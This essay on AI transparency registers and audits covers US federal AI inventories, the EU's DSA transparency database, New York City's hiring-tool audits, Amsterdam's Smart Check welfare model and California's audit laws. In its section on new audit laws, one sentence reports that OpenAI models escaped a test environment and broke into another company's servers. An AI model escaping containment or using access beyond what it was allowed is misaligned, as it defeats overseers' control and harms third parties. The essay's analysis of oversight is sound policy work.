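US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% from 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% increase because it starts from a lower 2024 total. Both increases partly reflect changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had mainly changed what it reported. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, parts of the intelligence community and DOGE's work.

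Agencies have to disclose more about "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The White House budget office, OMB, requires minimum safeguards for these uses, such as testing, an impact assessment and a way to appeal. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in 2025. Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tabulation of the same data by AI Analytics, found that agencies reported an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 and left that field blank for 317. A blank doesn't prove that people can't appeal, and many of the 445 were not yet in use.

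The words "principal basis" also give agencies a way to avoid the riskier category. Between 2024 and 2025 they moved 32 uses out of it, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, agencies said the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. In the humanities grants case, the government's lawyers similarly argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out context. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

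Even an entry with little detail can be useful. The 2025 inventory lists two tools that one health agency uses to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity, equity and inclusion. The humanities grantees had no such warning. A grant applicant who finds such an entry can ask the agency for the prompt, the test results and the impact assessment, although it may refuse.

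### The EPA's impact assessments

On 5 March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group asked the EPA for records about its use of AI in assessing chemicals, including the tools it had used to screen seven of them. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the EPA found only its public inventory and the final impact assessments for its high-impact tools. It withheld the assessments and said it had no records in 13 other categories. The groups announced an appeal on 15 September.

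The EPA relied on the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies keep internal advice confidential so that staff can speak frankly before a decision. That is a good reason to withhold an analyst's draft criticism of her boss's favourite project, but a weaker one to withhold a final assessment of a tool already in use. The EPA could argue, though, that the assessment was advice on whether to use the tool. PEER's account also gives only one side of the dispute.

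The EPA's one high-impact tool in operation helps choose which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect, according to the National Law Review. Its developers trained it on past compliance data. If inspectors rarely visited a certain district, the data will contain few violations from there, and the tool may keep recommending inspections elsewhere. An outsider would look in the impact assessment to find out whether anyone had checked for this. The EPA could release the assessment after blacking out any passages that might help a polluter avoid inspection.

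### Explaining 21 million decisions a day

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the best evidence of what happens when organisations must explain decisions in bulk. Whenever an online platform removes or restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement covers the restriction, the facts behind it, whether the platform used automation, the law or term of service that the user broke, and how to seek redress. The platform also files a version without personal data in a public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement the most developed existing record with prescribed content for individual decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes that earlier transparency reports gave only totals for six months or more.

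The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements for a recent period of 180 days, from 367 platforms. The platforms had made 43% of the decisions fully automatically. The total comes to

3,804,771,378 ÷ 180 ≈ 21.1 million statements a day

Reading a single day's statements at one minute each would take about 176 people a full year. Researchers have to analyse them with software, so what they can learn from the database is limited by the boxes that platforms tick.

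The most common reason in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examines another catch-all, "scope of platform service", which can cover anything from nudity to a post in the wrong language. The eight largest social media platforms used it for 42.68% of decisions on average when the database was new and for 41.04% about a year later. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields.

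Tessa and colleagues examined 1.58 billion statements to find out whether platforms had moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Facebook's reported account restrictions jumped on 29 September, but the company had justified them with one broad section of its terms, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were related to politics. LinkedIn's figures jumped on 11 September. Its staff, using the same form as Facebook, had labelled the comments involved as harmful to civic discourse or elections. The comments also dated from mid-July, between the election and the choice of the Commission's president, so the researchers could link LinkedIn's decisions to the elections with some confidence.

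The reporting form is part of the problem. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed the 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and concluded that its structure didn't fully suit what platforms needed to report. They also found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the most inconsistent.

In the later data, X still described 99% of its decisions as purely manual and reported no delay in making them, although it mostly acted against synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are hard for people to spot quickly. Facebook and Instagram reported a lot of fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but none in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). On one day, TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements that dated its moderation of a post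 before the post's publication. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a simple check would have caught them.

The European Commission introduced common templates for the platforms' periodic reports from July 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first of these reports with 630 million statements and found faults at all eight platforms. The law requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

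Outsiders could find these contradictions only because the data were public, which is an achievement. But the database doesn't contain the posts, so a researcher who can tell that X's account of its own work is implausible still can't tell whether X was right to remove a particular video. She also can't see the prompt or internal manual used to make the decision.

The users know what they posted, and they have corrected far more mistakes than the researchers could. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that people contested 165 million decisions with the platforms in the law's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Users presumably contest the decisions that look most wrong, so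 these rates are a poor guide to how often other decisions are wrong. It is also unclear how many people would have appealed without a statement of reasons. Still, nearly 50 million reversals are strong evidence that giving users a notice and a usable way to appeal gets individual decisions corrected. It is unknown whether the platforms also corrected the rules behind those decisions.

### What an auditor does

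An auditor doesn't have to wait for someone to complain. Suppose one examines the benefits office's model that marks claims for investigation. Her work has six steps:

1. Standard. She fixes in advance what would count as a failure. For example, honest lodgers should be at most 1.25 times as likely to be marked as other honest claimants.
2. Access. She obtains the data, documents and use of the system that she needs.
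3. Sampling. She chooses the claims herself and includes some that the model left unmarked.
4. Test. She compares the results for lodgers and others.
5. Finding. She reports whether the model met the standard and how certain she is.
6. Remedy. Someone with authority fixes or stops the model and reopens the affected claims.

The auditor's access to data limits every later step of the audit. If the office gives her only the 50 claims that the model marked, she can see that 20 came from lodgers, but not whether the model marked lodgers' claims more often than others. If it gives her all 1,000 claims, she can see that 100 came from lodgers. The model marked 20% of those and 3.3% of the others, so it was six times as likely to mark a lodger's claim.

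That ratio doesn't show whether the model met her standard, which concerns honest claimants. For that she needs the results of investigations, but nobody has investigated the unmarked claims, so the office would have to investigate a random sample of them. She has to rerun claims with the word "lodger" changed to find out whether the word itself caused the difference, and she needs the prompt to trace the cause to an instruction. A supplier that refuses to let her run the model can therefore leave her able to report a disparity but not its cause.

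### New York's impact ratio

New York City wrote a simple test into law. Since 2023, employers there have had to get an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men:

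impact ratio for women = (28 ÷ 100) ÷ (40 ÷ 100) = 0.70

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1.00, given enough applicants. The ratio also doesn't show whether the 12 extra men were better qualified, or whether the job advert had already put off many good women. An employer can also raise the ratio without interviewing any more women. If the tool rejected five more men, the ratio would be 28 ÷ 35, or 0.80.

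Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 7% of samples of this size. If the same rates had come from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. The law also requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 or with a disability without affecting the published figures.

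For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of several hundred employers for the required audits and notices, and they found very few. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. Outsiders can't tell which, and the researchers named their paper after this problem.

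The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law and reported in December 2025 that its enforcement was ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any, as would be expected when applicants rarely know that software rejected them. The comptroller's staff also reviewed the same companies the department had checked and found many more possible violations, a difference that came from how closely each had looked.

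### Amsterdam's fraud model

Amsterdam took far more care than most New York employers. The city wanted a model to decide which welfare applications to review more closely, which caseworkers had done using rules and intuition. The plan was sensitive because the Dutch tax authorities had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project jointly in 2025.

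The city called the model Smart Check. Its developers chose a type that lets people see how much each fact adds to an applicant's score. They left out nationality and gender, and facts, such as postcodes, that could stand in for them. They trained it on past investigations, hired outside reviewers, and consulted the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits.

When the developers tested the first version, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. They gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the difference largely disappeared. The Participation Council remained firmly opposed. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects in the first place, and reweighting could not resolve that objection.

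In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications. The bias came back in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. A correction that works on old cases may fail on new applicants, who can differ in ways nobody measured. Smart Check also flagged more people than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications with real problems. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, and the city went back to its old method.

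The documentation and tests let the city discover during a short pilot that the model had failed, before using it on every applicant for years. They didn't make the model fair or win over the people it would have been used on. The developers had written down what the model was for and measured who it flagged, so its defenders couldn't easily use some other number to claim success. The city also gave the journalists enough material to test the model themselves. Robodebt's officials had been warned too, but they had no pilot result to answer for, and they continued the scheme.

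Amsterdam's decision also depended on a politician who was willing to stop the project, since a written record would not have forced him to. Returning to caseworkers was not obviously fairer to applicants, because an organisation that examines its model more closely than its staff will find more faults in the model.

### Who the new audit laws reach

In 2026 California passed two laws on independent AI audits, described in the law firm Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download*. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on both laws and asked for expert advice on further measures, such as placing auditors permanently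 inside the leading AI companies.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

These measures differ in whether they would help someone whose case a machine-generated rule decides:

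| Measure | Whom it concerns | Would it reach the benefits office's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Employers that use certain hiring tools | No, but it reaches the standards in a hiring tool |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that verify AI systems, and the systems they assess | Perhaps the underlying model, but probably not the office's prompt |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Only if the office hires a registered auditor |
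| Governor Newsom's proposals | Leading AI developers | No |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No |

Audits of developers can cover one important kind of machine-generated rule, the rubrics that language models write for training other models. Outsiders can't see these rubrics, but an auditor working inside the developer could ask for them and check, for example, how many points they give for asking a child's weight. She might not do so, because the proposals for such audits concentrate on dangers such as loss of control.

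The benefits office would learn little about its own rule from a clean audit of the developer. The model could be safe and well documented even if the office had prompted it to be suspicious of lodgers. Someone also has to audit how the office uses the model, and neither the accord nor the governor's proposals require that.

### Cost and box-ticking

Critics say registers and audits cost too much and that organisations learn to fill in forms without changing anything. The evidence for the second complaint is strong. Platforms tick the vaguest box, agencies leave the questions about safeguards blank, and employers in New York decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

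Stricter deadlines have helped somewhat. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the missing information for 90 high-impact uses and took four others out of operation. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. But the Energy Department reclassified the two high-impact uses it had in operation, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, so that the requirements no longer applied to them. Reclassifying an office assistant may well be correct, but the agency that benefits from the change also approves it, and nobody outside has to agree. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

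Penalties also come slowly. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over transparency, but Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change in X's reports over the following year.

Whether an audit is worth its cost depends mostly on what the auditor checks. The invented heating grant rule wrongly refuses about 50 people with medical conditions a year, who lose $600 each, or about $30,000 in total. If an audit costs $20,000, an auditor who tests the rule on such people will find the fault, and the audit will have been worth the money within a year. An auditor who only confirms that every field in the record has an entry will miss the fault, because the office filled in every field and noted the missing chapter of the staff manual.

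The organisation usually hires its own auditor, as employers do in New York, and it has reason to prefer one who checks only that the fields are filled in. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the organisation. It could also keep costs down by auditing at random. If it picked 12 of the UK's 136 records each year and demanded the test cases behind them, each record would have about a 9% chance of being picked, and the department responsible would have to show that the entry was true. Even random audits may not be justified for a system that handles grants to a few hundred households, but they are for one that can cut off someone's income.
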